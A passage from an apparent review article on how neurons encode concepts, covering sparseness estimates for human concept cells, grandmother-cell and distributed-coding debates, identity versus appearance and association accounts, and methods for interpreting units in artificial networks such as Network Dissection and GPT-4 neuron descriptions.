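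The table shows what different values of $a$ would mean for a brain with a billion MTL neurons and 20,000 familiar things. Waydo and colleagues assume between 10,000 and 30,000 things, so for a sparseness of 0.54% they estimate that each neuron responds to 50 to 150 of them.

| Sparseness | Neurons that respond to one thing | Things that drive one neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005% (grandmother cells with duplicates) | 50,000 | 1 |
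| 0.23% | 2.3 million | 46 |
| 0.54% | 5.4 million | 108 |
| 1.2% | 12 million | 240 |

On the middle estimate, Aniston would have over five million neurons, but each of them would also respond to about a hundred other things.

### Biases in the estimate

The model fits the data less well than Waydo and colleagues suggest. At a sparseness of 0.54%, it predicts that 15.9 units per session would respond to at least one picture. On average only 7.9 did, although together they responded to nearly as many pictures as predicted (16.4 instead of 17.9). This is probably because the units differ. Some may play no part in recognition, and the rest respond to more pictures than the average implies. When the team left out half of the unresponsive units, the mean estimate of sparseness rose from 0.54% to 0.9%.

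Other biases make the estimate too high. For example, a multi-unit looks less selective than the neurons it combines. If two-thirds of the units were multi-units with three neurons each, 0.54% per unit would mean about 0.23% per neuron. But multi-units alone could not explain the gap between 0.54% and 0.005%, because the average unit would have to contain over 100 neurons.

The pictures also showed things that were unusually familiar to the patients, namely celebrities, landmarks and family members. If the brain devotes more neurons to such things, grandmother cells would be easier to find than the 0.5% calculation suggests. However, 88 pictures cover at most 0.44% of 20,000 things, and 19% of the units responded to them in an average session. If each neuron stood for only one concept, these things would need about 43 times their equal share of neurons.

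This comparison assumes that the researchers did not choose pictures already known to drive those units. Waydo and colleagues do not say in their main text whether they used screening or testing sessions. Their largest session had 114 pictures, the same number as the largest screening session in the 2005 study, while the largest testing session in that study had 110. If they included testing sessions, their estimate would be too high.

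Silent neurons could change the sparseness estimate the most. In one part of the hippocampus, as many as 120 to 140 neurons lie within range of a four-wire electrode, but researchers typically identify only one to five units per electrode. Most of the others stay silent for the whole session. If researchers detect three neurons out of 130 and the rest respond to none of the pictures, the average sparseness falls from 0.54% to about 0.012% (0.54% × 3/130). Each neuron would then respond to only two or three things on average, which is close to what the grandmother-cell hypothesis predicts.

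But this estimate is an average over cells that mostly did not respond, and each cell that did respond would still respond to many things. The estimate is therefore fairly good evidence that the known concept cells are not grandmother cells, but it cannot rule out grandmother cells among the silent neurons. Waydo and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound for this reason.

They also consider whether the neurons might signal that something is recent or familiar, rather than what it is. The relevant set might then be the few hundred things that this memory system is currently tracking. A sparseness of 0.54% would mean that each neuron responds to one or a few of them, which would make it look much more like a temporary grandmother cell.

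### Can a localist reading survive these numbers?

In 2008 Quian Quiroga, Kreiman, Koch and Fried argued from this evidence that the MTL uses sparse coding but not grandmother-cell coding. Bowers suggested in 2009 that the 50 to 150 stimuli that drive a neuron might all represent the same person. Plaut and McClelland explain that this cannot be right, because if a neuron with a sparseness of 0.2% responded to only one thing, the person would know only 500 things, which is far too few.

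Bowers also argues from the cells' selectivity. He told Discover magazine he was struck that researchers can find a neuron that responds to only one face out of a hundred, since in a network-based code each neuron should respond to most of them. This is a good objection to a dense code, in which each thing activates a large share of the neurons, but a sparse distributed code would also produce such selective responses. At a sparseness of 0.54%, each neuron would respond to about 108 things out of 20,000, but about three-quarters of the neurons that respond to any of 100 randomly chosen things would respond to only one of them.

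Plaut and McClelland add that distributed models do not have to be dense. When a network learns a task in which similar inputs need different outputs, as with faces and words, it tends to develop sparser activity, which prevents the things it has learned from interfering with each other. This answers Bowers, but it also means that selectivity alone is weak evidence against distributed models, because they are compatible with almost any amount of it.

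Bowers has a stronger argument when he complains that critics test the wrong stimuli. In 2017 Chang and Tsao reported that face cells in monkeys each respond to a single dimension of a 50-dimensional "face space", and that about 200 of these cells together identify a face. They presented this as evidence against cells for individual faces, but the monkeys did not know the people in the pictures. *Researchers keep rejecting grandmother cells* extends the complaint to the main evidence against grandmother cells in the visual system. The complaint does not apply to the MTL studies, however, because most of their pictures showed things the patients knew.

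Page also defends localist coding against evidence from groups of neurons. In 1996 Abbott, Rolls and Tovee analysed recordings from 14 face-responsive neurons in monkeys. The number of faces the researchers could distinguish from the neurons' responses grew exponentially with the number of neurons they used, and they concluded that the code was distributed. Page replies that a localist code would produce the same result. A cell for his great-aunt would respond fairly strongly to his grandmother, who looked like her, and much less to the wrestler Giant Haystacks, so it would help an observer tell these two apart even though it represents neither of them. Page simulated a localist network with a set of 110 faces and reproduced the exponential growth.

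Page's reply succeeds, but it makes this version of the hypothesis hard to test. Every neuron responds most strongly to something, even in a distributed code, and a high enough threshold will make almost any neuron look selective for one thing. Raising the threshold from three standard deviations to five halved the sparseness estimate of Waydo and colleagues. Page's distinctive claim is that the rest of the system uses the maximal response to identify one particular person, and spike counts cannot show whether it does.

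Plaut and McClelland make a related point with a 1981 model of reading, which has units for letter strokes, letters and words. The input *blur* strongly activates the unit for *blur*, but it also partly activates the unit for *blue*, so activity alone does not show which word a unit stands for. But if the unit for *time* is deleted, the model can no longer recognize *time* as a word. The knowledge of that word is stored in the connections of one unit, even though the activity spreads over several. Plaut and McClelland argue that Bowers's hypothesis is about where the knowledge is, while his evidence is about activity. Thomas and French (2016), in *Grandmother cells*, accept that such finely tuned neurons may exist but doubt their importance.

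### Interpreting a single cell

Asim Roy, another defender of localist coding, uses a less strict definition. In *A theory of the brain* (2012), he calls a cell localist if its firing has "meaning and interpretation" on its own, whatever other cells are doing. Such a cell may have duplicates and may respond to more than one thing, just as a unit for the letter T responds to many words.

Roy's best example is a 2010 experiment by Cerf and colleagues. In each patient, they found four MTL neurons that each responded to a different picture. The patient then saw two of these pictures overlaid, each at 50% visibility, and tried to bring out one of them by thinking about it. Every tenth of a second, a computer adjusted the visibility of the pictures according to the firing of the four neurons. Patients brought the target fully into view in 596 of 864 trials (69%). Roy treats the firing of an Aniston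 neuron in this experiment as equivalent to the patient saying that she is thinking about Aniston.

However, the computer only had to decide between two known pictures. Outside the game, if the neuron responds to 108 things, an observer who sees it fire still has 108 candidates. If a second neuron also responds to Aniston but is otherwise independent of the first, both would respond to about 108 × 0.0054, or 0.6, other things on average. Two or three suitable neurons would therefore usually be enough to identify her, which fits the 2005 team's claim that an observer could identify a person from a very small number of neurons.

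Roy also cites an estimate that 40% of MTL cells have this explicit tuning. In the 2005 data, 39% of the responsive units were invariant, but these invariant units made up only 5% of all recorded units. In *An extension of the localist representation theory*, Roy also counts cells for whole categories, such as animals or houses, as grandmother cells. This broader definition makes grandmother cells easier to find, but it drops the idea of a cell for one particular individual.

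That raises the problem of what counts as one thing. Plaut and McClelland give the example of a piece of toast that Bowers had for breakfast. He had never seen it before, so he could not have recognised it with a neuron for that piece. A neuron for toast in general would work, but there are many kinds of toast, and some of their differences matter in some situations. Wherever the localist stops adding neurons, one neuron will stand for things that a person can tell apart. If each piece of toast gets its own neuron instead, recognising a new piece will depend on many neurons, so the code is distributed.

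Bowers replies that the theory needs a separate neuron only for each thing a person can identify individually. A neuron for tulips in general could identify a tulip on the dining table, while activity at earlier stages of vision would represent its details. This deals with the worry that the brain would run out of neurons, but it also means that the tulip neuron is only part of the representation. Collins and Jin (2006), in *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, came to a similar view when they compared the 2005 data with the hypothesis. They found that a grandmother-cell code can be efficient, but that it needs to work alongside other cells that carry a distributed code of the input.

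Quian Quiroga and Kreiman propose treating localist and distributed codes as parts of one continuum and measuring sparseness. They suggest that the brain uses distributed codes in early sensory areas and sparser, more invariant codes in higher ones. Measuring sparseness avoids much of the argument over definitions, but it doesn't distinguish a neuron that responds to a hundred related things from one that responds to a hundred unrelated things. Plaut and McClelland call the second kind of response "multiplex", and researchers who study artificial networks call such units polysemantic.

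### Word meaning in the hippocampus

Recent studies of language have found distributed patterns in the same part of the brain. Vladimir Gubailovsky (2026), in a Russian news report for TechInsider, describes a *Nature Neuroscience* study in which researchers recorded single neurons in the hippocampus of ten epilepsy patients as they listened to recorded stories. The researchers used a mathematical model to relate the neurons' firing to the words. The firing reflected what the words meant, even after the researchers accounted for speech sounds and grammar. Each word produced a complex response across the group of neurons, and no single cell held a word's meaning.

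*Attention is all you need (in the brain)*, a 2025 preprint, describes hippocampal recordings from people listening to podcasts. The researchers borrowed a hypothesis from large language models, which adjust their representation of each word according to the words around it. They proposed that the neurons' response to a word in context is a weighted sum of their usual responses to that word and to the words that modify it. In "river bank", for example, the response to "bank" would shift towards the response to "river".

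*Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (2025) reports a broadly similar result from 721 neurons in 24 people who were remembering pictures from five categories. The researchers trained models to identify the category from the neurons' firing and found that the useful information was spread across the recorded group.

These findings are evidence against one neuron per word, but they do not necessarily conflict with concept cells. In a screening session, researchers test a few chosen people and things and count only responses above a high threshold. A model that relates firing to word meaning across a whole story can also detect changes in firing rate too small to pass that threshold. Page's argument about his great-aunt also applies here, because a cell that fires strongly to one concept and weakly to related ones would contribute to a distributed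 pattern.

The results may still disagree about how many neurons respond to a given thing. At a sparseness of 0.54%, a recording of 42 units would contain on average only 0.23 units that respond strongly to it. If an ordinary word strongly drives many of the recorded neurons, the hippocampus must use a much denser code for words than for the people and places in screening sessions. If most of the responses are weak, both results can be true. The best test would record the same neurons during both tasks. A cell that responds to a picture of a dog and to the written word "dog" should also respond when the word comes up in a story, and more strongly than to most other words.

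The two kinds of study may also measure different stages of processing. Katlowitz (2025) reports that the hippocampus continues to process word meaning under general anaesthesia, so at least some of this activity does not require the patient to follow a story consciously. By contrast, patients in the picture-and-name tests for concept cells are awake and paying attention.

Concept cells seem to take part in ordinary reading. *Hippocampal Cells Track Pronouns to Link Them With People* (Feenstra) describes a study in which pronouns reactivated the responses of hippocampal neurons to particular concepts. The word "she" can refer to almost any woman, so a neuron that responds to it only when it refers to one woman must be tracking whom the sentence is about. Perhaps a small group of concept cells tracks who is in the story, while a larger population represents what the words mean.

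## Do concept cells track meaning, appearance or association?

If a typical MTL neuron responds to dozens of familiar things, as the sparseness estimates suggest, something must determine which ones. On the identity account, a concept cell responds to a particular person or thing, however it appears. A cell for Jennifer Aniston should respond about equally to pictures of her in different clothes and poses. If it also responds to other people, they should be no more similar to her, and no more closely connected with her, than people picked at random.

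If concept cells track appearance, each cell responds to a combination of visual features that most pictures of one person share, such as face shape and skin tone. The cell should then also respond to pictures of anyone else with those features, including people the patient has never seen.

On the association account, the cell responds to things that the patient has connected through experience. The cell should therefore start responding to a new thing soon after the patient learns to connect it with one that the cell already responds to, even if the two look nothing alike.

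### Different pictures of one person

The 2005 study showed each picture only six times, which is too few to tell whether a neuron responds slightly more to one picture of Aniston than to another. In *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020) used three pictures of each person or thing and its written and spoken name, as in the 2009 study, but presented each of these 30 times. They recorded 450 units in six patients, and 35 of them responded. Some responded to more than one person, which gave 47 pairings of a unit with a person or thing. One hippocampal unit fired about 3.7 spikes a second at rest and 14.2 when the patient saw a picture of the actor Jackie Chan or saw or heard his name.

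A unit that responded to one picture of a person had a 78% chance of responding to another. When two pictures of the same person both produced a response, the responses differed significantly in strength in only 20% of cases and in timing in 8%. The team also trained a decoder, a program that predicts what the patient was seeing or hearing from the number of spikes on a single trial. It could usually detect whether the patient was seeing someone the unit responded to, but it could tell the effective stimuli apart in only seven of the 35 units. With three pictures of the Argentine celebrity Charlotte Caniggia, it was right 30% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance.

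This fits the identity account, but the same lack of detail appears when a neuron responds to two different people. The researchers compared their results with recordings of such neurons from *Encoding of long-term associations through neural unitization* (Rey, De Falco and colleagues, 2018). Response strength differed in 14% of the pairs of people, so it distinguished two people no better than two pictures of one person. Timing did differ about twice as often. These neurons seem to respond in a nearly all-or-none way to whatever drives them. A cell tuned to a broad range of facial features could therefore respond equally to three pictures of Jackie Chan, since all three show his features.

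Responses to names distinguish the accounts better than responses to pictures do. The units responded to the written name in 38% of the 47 pairings and to the spoken name in 45%, more often in the hippocampus than in the amygdala. These responses came later than responses to pictures. Visual features alone cannot explain the responses to names, because the brain has to work out whose name it is before the cell fires. This would be true even if the name made the patient imagine the face, which could account for the delay.

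### Learning to connect a person with a place

*Rapid Encoding of New Memories by Individual Neurons in the Human Brain* (Ison, Quian Quiroga and Fried, 2015) tested the association account by creating associations during the recording. The researchers first found pictures that drove a neuron, then paired each with a picture that did not. One picture in each pair showed a person or an animal and the other a landmark. They then cut out the person or animal and placed it in front of the landmark, as if it had been photographed there.

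The patients first saw the separate pictures, then saw the combined pictures and practised matching each person to the right landmark. Afterwards they saw the separate pictures again. The session took less than half an hour, and patients typically learned a pair after two trials.

In one patient, a hippocampal unit fired 13.1 spikes a second to a picture of a relative and 3.6 to the Eiffel Tower, no more than its baseline. After the patient had seen the relative in front of the tower once, the unit fired 7.6 spikes a second to the tower alone. Its average response to the other landmarks fell slightly, so growing familiarity with the pictures does not explain the increase.

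Across 14 patients, 51 of 613 units responded to a picture before learning. Of these, 21 (41%) began to respond selectively to the picture newly paired with it, compared with the two or three expected by chance. Only 12 of the 562 initially unresponsive units responded to anything afterwards, which is fewer than expected by chance. Learning therefore seems to have widened the responses of cells that already responded to one member of the pair, rather than recruiting new cells.

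The appearance account cannot explain this, because the Eiffel Tower does not look like the patient's relative. The identity account can, if the tower reminded the patient of the relative. A concept cell also fires when the patient merely recalls its preferred item, so the unit might still have been responding only to the relative. Ison and colleagues checked the timing, since being reminded of someone should take longer than seeing them. In eight of the 21 units, the response to the new partner did start later, as it would if the patient had recalled the original item. The other 13 showed no significant delay, which is fairly good evidence that those cells had changed what they responded to, although with so few trials the test could have missed a short delay.

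Associations that patients already have show a similar but weaker effect. De Falco, Ison and colleagues (2016), in *Long-term coding of personal and universal associations underlying the memory web*, measured how closely patients connected people and places they knew, using the patients' own ratings and a web-based measure. When a neuron responded to several of these people and places, they were usually related. According to Rey and colleagues (2020), the study estimated that a neuron responding to one thing has about a 4% chance of responding to another closely associated with it, compared with less than 1% for an unrelated thing.

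Part of the large gap between 41% and 4% may arise because Ison and colleagues used a looser definition of a response. They also suggest that some new associations may fade while others last, but no one could follow the same neurons for long enough to check. Either way, most cells that respond to Bill Clinton do not respond to Hillary Clinton, so association can explain some of a cell's extra responses but is far from enough to predict them.

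### The Mr. T cell

Some individual cells are hard to explain by appearance. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, describe a cell that responded to several photographs of the actor Mr. T and to his written name. It also responded to Dolph Lundgren, but not to Sylvester Stallone. All three acted in the *Rocky* films, and Mr. T and Lundgren look very different. Another hippocampal neuron responded to the inside and outside of an aeroplane and to Leslie Nielsen, who starred in the comedy *Airplane!*

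Arruda and Quian Quiroga argue that the first cell reflects the patient's own experience, because a cell that represented characters in the *Rocky* films would have responded to Stallone too. However, Mr. T and Lundgren both played Rocky's opponents, so the cell might have represented only those opponents. The researchers also chose these examples after seeing the responses. The examples show that the same cell can respond to people who look different, but not how common such cells are or what the patient was remembering.

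### Neurons that respond to similar faces

The best evidence for the appearance account comes from Runnan Cao, Shuo Wang and colleagues (2025). For *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala*, they recorded 2,082 neurons in the amygdala and hippocampus of 12 patients and analysed the 1,577 that fired often enough. The patients saw 500 photographs of 50 celebrities, ten of each, and pressed a button whenever a photograph appeared twice in a row. The analysis left out these repeats, so it used each photograph only once.

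The team classed 155 neurons as identity neurons. To qualify, a neuron's firing had to vary significantly between celebrities, and its response to at least one celebrity had to be two standard deviations above its average response to all 50. Fifty-three of these neurons responded to one celebrity and 102 to several, usually two or three.

To find out whether those two or three people looked alike, the researchers ran the photographs through VGG-Face, an artificial network trained to recognise faces. Another program then arranged the photographs on a flat map, with faces that produced similar activations in the network close together. The network had no information about the celebrities' lives, and the map did not use the neural recordings. For each neuron, the researchers plotted the firing rate at each photograph's position, smoothed the result, and looked for regions with more firing than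 in 1,000 random reshufflings of the data.

For 42 of the 102 neurons, all the celebrities the neuron responded to lay within one region of the map. These regions each covered about 2% to 10% of the map, and the faces within a region tended to share features such as skin tone, eye shape and lip thickness. The team also found neurons that responded to a region of the map but didn't meet the criteria for identity neurons. It calls all such cells feature neurons.

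People who look alike may also be connected in other ways, so five patients rated every pair of celebrities for both visual similarity and how related they seemed. The two ratings had an average correlation of 0.40. Of the 62 neurons in these patients that responded to several celebrities, 16 followed only visual similarity, six only relatedness, 21 both and 19 neither. Some neurons therefore fit the appearance account and some fit the association account, but the largest group followed both ratings and so doesn't favor either account.

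A more direct test used 144 people the patients had never seen. For 26 neurons, the region measured with the celebrities also contained some of these strangers. These neurons fired more to strangers inside their regions than to strangers outside, as the appearance account predicts. The effect was statistically significant but small (standardised effect size 0.18). In a separate experiment, 61 of 658 neurons responded to a region in a set of computer-generated faces, which patients could have known almost nothing about.

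The group reported similar results for objects in *A neuronal code for object representation and memory in the human amygdala* (Cao, Brunner and colleagues, 2025), where 89 of 874 neurons responded to pictures in a region of a map of objects. One neuron that responded to chairs also responded to a picture labelled "apple", which showed a room with pictures of apples in it. The team treats this as a response to appearance rather than category. But a room has more to do with chairs than with apples, so meaning could explain the response just as well.

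### Are the feature neurons real?

One of Arruda and Quian Quiroga's objections to the face study is that each photograph appeared only once and the threshold was only two standard deviations, so many responses could be false positives. (The 2005 study required five standard deviations above baseline.) This is a serious problem for the count of identity neurons. If none of the 1,577 neurons distinguished between celebrities, about 79 would have passed the first test, which used a 5% significance level. The second test would have removed few of them, because among 50 random values, usually about one is at least two standard deviations above the average. Up to half of the 155 identity neurons could therefore be false positives.

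The objection is weaker against the regions. The response to a celebrity combined the responses to ten photographs, so it did not depend on a single trial, and the team identified the regions with a separate test. Celebrities selected because of noise would rarely have fallen together in such a small part of the map. However, the researchers gave each neuron several chances to pass, because they made a separate map for each of several layers of the network.

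Cao and colleagues also used a web-based measure of association, which compared how often two celebrities' names appeared together with how often each appeared alone. Celebrities who activated the same neuron were no more closely associated than other pairs, even for neurons that responded to celebrities who did not look alike. This conflict with De Falco and colleagues' findings might also be due to false positives, since real association cells may have been hard to detect among many false ones. The choice of pictures could also matter, because every patient in the face study saw the same 50 celebrities, some of whom were unfamiliar.

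Arruda and Quian Quiroga also think the regions look arbitrary, with weak responses inside them and strong responses outside. But a single noisy trial per photograph would produce this pattern even if the neuron had a clear preference, so the pattern is better evidence that the data are poor than that the appearance account is wrong.

Their objection about timing is only partly right. They argue that responses at 438 milliseconds come too late for visual perception and probably reflect memory, but this figure is for neurons that responded to only one celebrity. The feature neurons among the identity neurons responded after 264 milliseconds, and neurons that followed relatedness after 387. Cao and colleagues would expect this order if the brain worked out the features first. But 264 milliseconds is still fairly late. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Computational single-neuron mechanisms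 of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe*, found that electrical signals from groups of cells in the hippocampus and amygdala begin to respond to pictures after about 150 milliseconds. That leaves about a tenth of a second in which knowledge about the person could affect the feature neurons' firing.

Finally, Arruda and Quian Quiroga say that relationships between the people, rather than their looks, might explain the regions. The face study had already acknowledged that it could not entirely rule this out. Its results with strangers are the best answer, because the patients had no shared history with them. The 2026 object study, published three months before these objections, gives a less purely visual account. It proposes that visual areas supply a map of features, and that MTL neurons respond to regions where objects are similar in both appearance and meaning.

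The evidence for some visual tuning in the MTL is reasonably good, but the size of the effect for strangers' faces suggests that the tuning is weak. The evidence does not show that cells which respond to both a person's picture and name are feature neurons, because the face study did not test names.

### An experiment to separate the accounts

A better experiment would combine the two groups' methods. Suppose a neuron responds to several pictures of a familiar person, Anna. The researchers could show the patient pictures of a stranger who looks like Anna and another who does not, showing each picture 30 times. They could then teach the patient that the second stranger works with Anna. They could also show Anna in a heavy disguise and tell the patient who it is. The table lists which pictures should make the neuron respond under each account.

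| Picture | Identity | Appearance | Association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna in disguise, when the patient knows it is her | yes | no | yes |
| Stranger who looks like Anna | no | yes | no |
| Stranger who looks different, before learning | no | no | no |
| Same stranger, after the patient learns the connection | no | no | yes |

The last row has the same problem as the Eiffel Tower, because the colleague might remind the patient of Anna. With 30 presentations, researchers could measure the timing precisely enough to detect most delays. The neuron might also respond in a way that fits none of the columns, for example to both the look-alike and the colleague, which would suggest that both appearance and association affect it.

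### How overlapping groups of cells might store memories

If associations do change what concept cells respond to, this could help explain how people remember events. Rey and colleagues proposed in 2020 that a group of MTL neurons represents each person or thing, and that the groups for associated things partly overlap. When a patient sees a second picture of Bill Clinton, about 80% of the neurons that responded to the first picture respond again. His written name activates about 40% of them, a picture of Hillary Clinton about 4%, and a picture of the footballer Lionel Messi less than 1%.

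Rey and colleagues assume that about 0.2% of neurons respond to a given person. With a billion MTL neurons, two million would respond to Bill Clinton, and 80,000 of these would also respond to Hillary Clinton. If the two groups were independent, they would share only about 4,000 neurons. An overlap of 80,000 could be enough for a picture of one person to activate some of the other's neurons and bring the other to mind. The remaining 96% of each group would respond to only one of the two, so the brain could still tell them apart.

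New memories could form in the same way. Suppose someone meets a friend in a café for the first time. Some neurons that respond to the friend would begin to respond to the café as well, as in the experiment by Ison and colleagues. Seeing the café later would activate these neurons, which could then activate the others that respond to the friend. The concept cells would store only who was where, while other parts of the brain stored details such as what the friend was wearing.

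The groups might not need to share neurons, though. *Plasticity of hippocampal memories in humans*, a 2017 review, describes a model in which separate neurons for a person and a place form direct connections when the two occur together. The place would activate the person's neurons through those connections, which could explain the eight units in the Ison study that responded later to the new partner. Ison and colleagues instead suggest that both the faster and slower responses could depend on shared neurons, with the faster cells forming the link and the slower ones responding once the patient recalls the original item.

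In *Concept and location neurons in the human brain* (2024), Mackay, Reber and colleagues recorded neurons while patients learned where items were. Concept cells, and parahippocampal neurons that responded to locations, fired more on trials that the patients later remembered. The proposal predicts this, but patients may also have paid more attention on those trials, which could have increased both the firing and the chance of remembering.

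Kolibius, Roux and colleagues (2023), in *Hippocampal neurons code individual episodic memories in humans*, argue that some neurons represent a whole event rather than the people and places in it. Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that such neurons might instead be responding to the same person or thing when the patient first imagines an event and again when recalling it. Telling these explanations apart requires comparing two events that involve the same person, as *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* did with pairs of stories. Almost all the neurons responded to the person in the same way in both stories, which favours overlapping groups of concept cells over neurons that represent whole events.

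## How do researchers find out what an artificial unit responds to?

Researchers can run a million inputs through an artificial network, far more than the hundred or so pictures they can show a patient in one session. They then have to work out from the recorded activations what a unit responds to. They commonly do this in four ways, each with a typical error.

### Looking at the top examples

The simplest method is to sort a dataset's inputs by how strongly they activate the unit and look at the top ten or twenty. If nearly all of them show dogs, the researcher calls the unit a dog unit. Screening sessions with patients work in roughly the same way, but on a much smaller scale.

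The typical error is to mistake a pattern in the dataset for a pattern in the unit. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) describe a clear case in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through BERT, a Google language model whose last layer can summarise a sentence as 768 numbers, and treated each number as the activation of one neuron.

The questions from the website Quora that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and others. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and described historical events. The top sentences from novels described someone handling an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher with only one of these datasets would have found a convincing description of the neuron that failed on the other two.

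To see how common this was, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set contained top examples or randomly chosen sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top examples for neurons but in only 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences, so they were not just imagining the patterns. But they also found one in 82% of the sets of top examples for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all 768 neurons. These percentages come from only 25 neurons and 33 random directions, but they suggest that a pattern in the top examples is poor evidence that a neuron stands for anything in particular.

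Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to the way BERT arranges sentences. BERT gives similar sentences similar numbers, and each dataset occupies its own region of the resulting space. The sentences at any given edge of a region therefore tend to resemble one another. A few unusual sentences also appeared repeatedly among the top examples, including a question about a Snoop Dogg lyric that appeared for 56 neurons. The illusion remained, however, when the team removed the most unusual sentences.

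Ranking sentences by activation also doesn't show how strongly they activate the neuron. When the team compared a neuron's ten highest activations in each of two datasets, the ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the rest, every top sentence from one dataset activated the neuron less than every top sentence from the other.

BERT's neurons may still have some consistent meaning. Researchers divided the sentences in each of four datasets into five groups by how strongly they activated a neuron, then checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. For 1.9% of neuron-word pairs, the trend appeared in all four datasets, which would almost never happen by chance.

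One precaution is to use a more varied dataset. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) drew its text from a collection of many smaller datasets and checked that the top examples for each unit came from at least two of them. Without this check, the dataset that activates a unit most strongly could supply all of that unit's top examples.

### Synthesising an input

A researcher can avoid depending on a dataset by constructing the input that activates the unit most, a method called activation maximisation. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, trace it to a 2009 paper by Dumitru Erhan, which defined the input to look for as

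$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x\| = \rho} h(x)$

Here $h(x)$ is the unit's activation for the input $x$, and $\rho$ is a fixed limit on the overall size of the input. Without this limit, increasing the contrast alone could often raise the activation. The search starts from a random image. A program calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the activation, adjusts all the pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeats. In a network that recognised handwritten digits, the search produced lines and curves for units in early layers and whole digits for units in late ones.

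The result may be an input the unit would never actually receive, and overlooking this is the typical error. The example unit from the first section had two inputs with weights 2 and −0.5, and a constant of 0.1. Among inputs of length 1, the one that activates it most is about (0.97, −0.24), which gives 2.16. But if the inputs are the brightness of two pixels, they cannot be negative. Among the inputs of length 1 that the unit can then receive, the one that activates it most is (1, 0), which gives 2.1. With thousands of pixels and many layers, the difference can be much larger, and the image may not look like any real object. Later versions of the method add restrictions that make the images look more natural. Chris Olah developed one of these versions in 2017, and the website OpenAI Microscope uses it to show images for every unit in several networks.

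The search also produces only one image at a time. If a unit responds to both dogs and cars, the image may show only one, and the researcher has to repeat the search from other starting points to find the other. Searching for text is even harder because a word, unlike a pixel's brightness, cannot be changed slightly. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) mentions a 2018 attempt to synthesise inputs for units in a small model that combined vision and language.

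### Matching units to labelled concepts

In the first two methods, a person has to look at the results and decide what they show. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced this judgement with a measurement. They assembled images labelled with 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, materials and colours. The labels marked the areas showing each concept. People had supplied most of the labels, and a program had added those for colours. The researchers then compared the labelled areas with the areas that activated each unit.

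This works because the units they studied are convolutional, meaning that each one applies the same weights at every position in an image. Its output is a map of where in the image it is active. For each unit $k$, the team set a threshold that only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset exceeded. They enlarged the map to the size of the image and kept the area above the threshold, $M_k(x)$. They compared it with $L_c(x)$, the area labelled with concept $c$, using the intersection over union (IoU):

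$IoU_{k,c} = \dfrac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$

The IoU is the number of pixels in both areas divided by the number in at least one. If a unit is active over 100 pixels, a dog covers 300, and the two areas share 60, the IoU is 60/340, or about 0.18. The team called a unit a detector for a concept if its IoU across the whole dataset was above 0.04, and labelled it with the concept that had the highest IoU.

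That cut-off is low. If the two areas are the same size, an IoU of 0.04 means they share only about 8% of their pixels. But a unit can miss the cut-off even if its activity lies entirely within the concept. Its active area is only about 0.5% of the dataset, so for a concept that fills a fifth of the dataset, such as sky in outdoor scenes, the IoU could not be much above 0.025.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, applied the method to VGG-16, a network trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. They used a 1% threshold and 1,825 concepts, which another program marked in the images. The 512 units in the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and eight colours. One unit matched aeroplanes, although the training labels named only scenes, such as airfields and runways. Its IoU was 0.09, but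 its peak activation distinguished pictures of aeroplanes from other pictures with 85.6% accuracy, with the two groups weighted equally. A low IoU can therefore mean that a unit detects an object without covering its outline.

Errors in Network Dissection typically occur when the right concept is missing from its list. The unit then gets the label of something similar, or no label. People described a unit in one network as responding to windows, for example, while Network Dissection labelled it "chequered". The method also gives each unit only its best label, so it can miss a second preference, as with a unit in another network that was active for both horses and dogs.

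Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, asked people to check the automatic labels. They tested AlexNet, here also trained to recognise scenes. In its last convolutional layer, people could describe what 194 of the 256 units responded to, and they described 114 of these as responding to objects. Raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels for the 194 units and 91% of the human-written descriptions. In the first layer, where most units respond to colours and textures, they accepted 37% and 82%.

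The 2017 work also included a test much like the one with random directions in BERT, but the result was the opposite. The team replaced AlexNet's 256 units with random mixtures that together contained the same information, and the number of distinct concepts they matched fell by 80%. The two networks are very different, which may explain part of the contrast, but the methods differ too. Zhou and colleagues show a mixture whose top images all appear to contain heads, but across the whole dataset it matched heads less well than a single unit did, which could not be seen from the top images alone.

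### Descriptions from a language model

A language model can describe a unit without a fixed list of concepts. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to describe the units of an older model, GPT-2 XL. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4 received five text excerpts that strongly activated a unit, each 64 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Each token came with the unit's activation, rounded to a whole number from 0 to 10. GPT-4 then wrote a short description of what the unit responded to.

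To test the description, the team had GPT-4 use it to predict the activation for each token in new excerpts, without being given the actual activations. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. It is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that more than 1,000 of the 307,200 descriptions scored at least 0.8 and that the vast majority scored poorly. Descriptions by people scored higher than GPT-4's. Scores may be low partly because many units respond to several unrelated things. The team also searched for mixtures of units that GPT-4 could describe well. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) explains that this raised the average score in one layer from 0.147 to 0.718. However, some improvement was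 almost guaranteed because the search selected mixtures for their high scores.

### What a correct description must predict

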